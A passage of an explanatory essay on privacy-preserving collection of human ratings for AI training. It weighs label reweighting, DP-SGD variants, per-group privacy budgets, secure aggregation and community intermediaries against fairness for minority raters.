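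Counting existing labels more than once is cheaper. If Dana's browser has already randomized her label, the company can give it five times the weight without weakening her protection, but this also magnifies the noise. With DP-SGD, the company can't simply copy her label five times, because the guarantee depends on a limit on each person's effect. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) tested a version of DP-SGD that draws examples from small groups more often and accounts for this in the privacy calculation. It reduced the gaps between groups, but on a dataset of faces it also lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points.

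Developers can also change how gradients are clipped. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on fairness and privacy, describes a method that sets a separate clipping limit for each group. This method has reduced unequal harm in experiments, but it does not guarantee fairness and requires a group label for each record. Another version of DP-SGD scales all gradients by the same factor, so it does not require group labels. In the abortion example, this scaling would keep the balance between the two sides at 80%. Demelius and colleagues found that it seldom made results worse but did not reliably make them fairer.

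Each group could also have its own ε. Raising the minority's ε to 2 would reduce its margin of error from 6.7 points to 4.1, but its members would have weaker protection than everyone else, even though they may be in the most danger. The higher ε on Dana's record would also reveal that she belongs to the group.

Secure aggregation is a better compromise for simple counts. Dana's device could split a single entry, such as "minority member who chose A", between two servers that add up the entries for each combination of group and answer. With a total ε of 1 covering both her religion and her choice, noise would add a typical error of about 0.2 points to the minority's share. For a group as small as PRISM's 31 Muslim participants, it would add about 6 points, still less than the 9 points from sampling. The company could then weight each group's result to match its share of the population. However,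 it would have to choose the groups in advance, and each further breakdown would use more of ε or need more noise. It also couldn't check who belonged to a group, so people could pose as members to gain influence.

A community organisation, such as a patients' association or a religious council, could recruit raters and pass only noisy totals to an AI company. Its members might trust it more than they trust the company, which would never hold their names. But the organisation would need technical skill and legal protection for the records, and it might mostly recruit people who share its leaders' views. A rater might also fear the organisation more than any other observer, since someone who quietly supports abortion rights may have more to lose if her congregation finds out than if her employer does.
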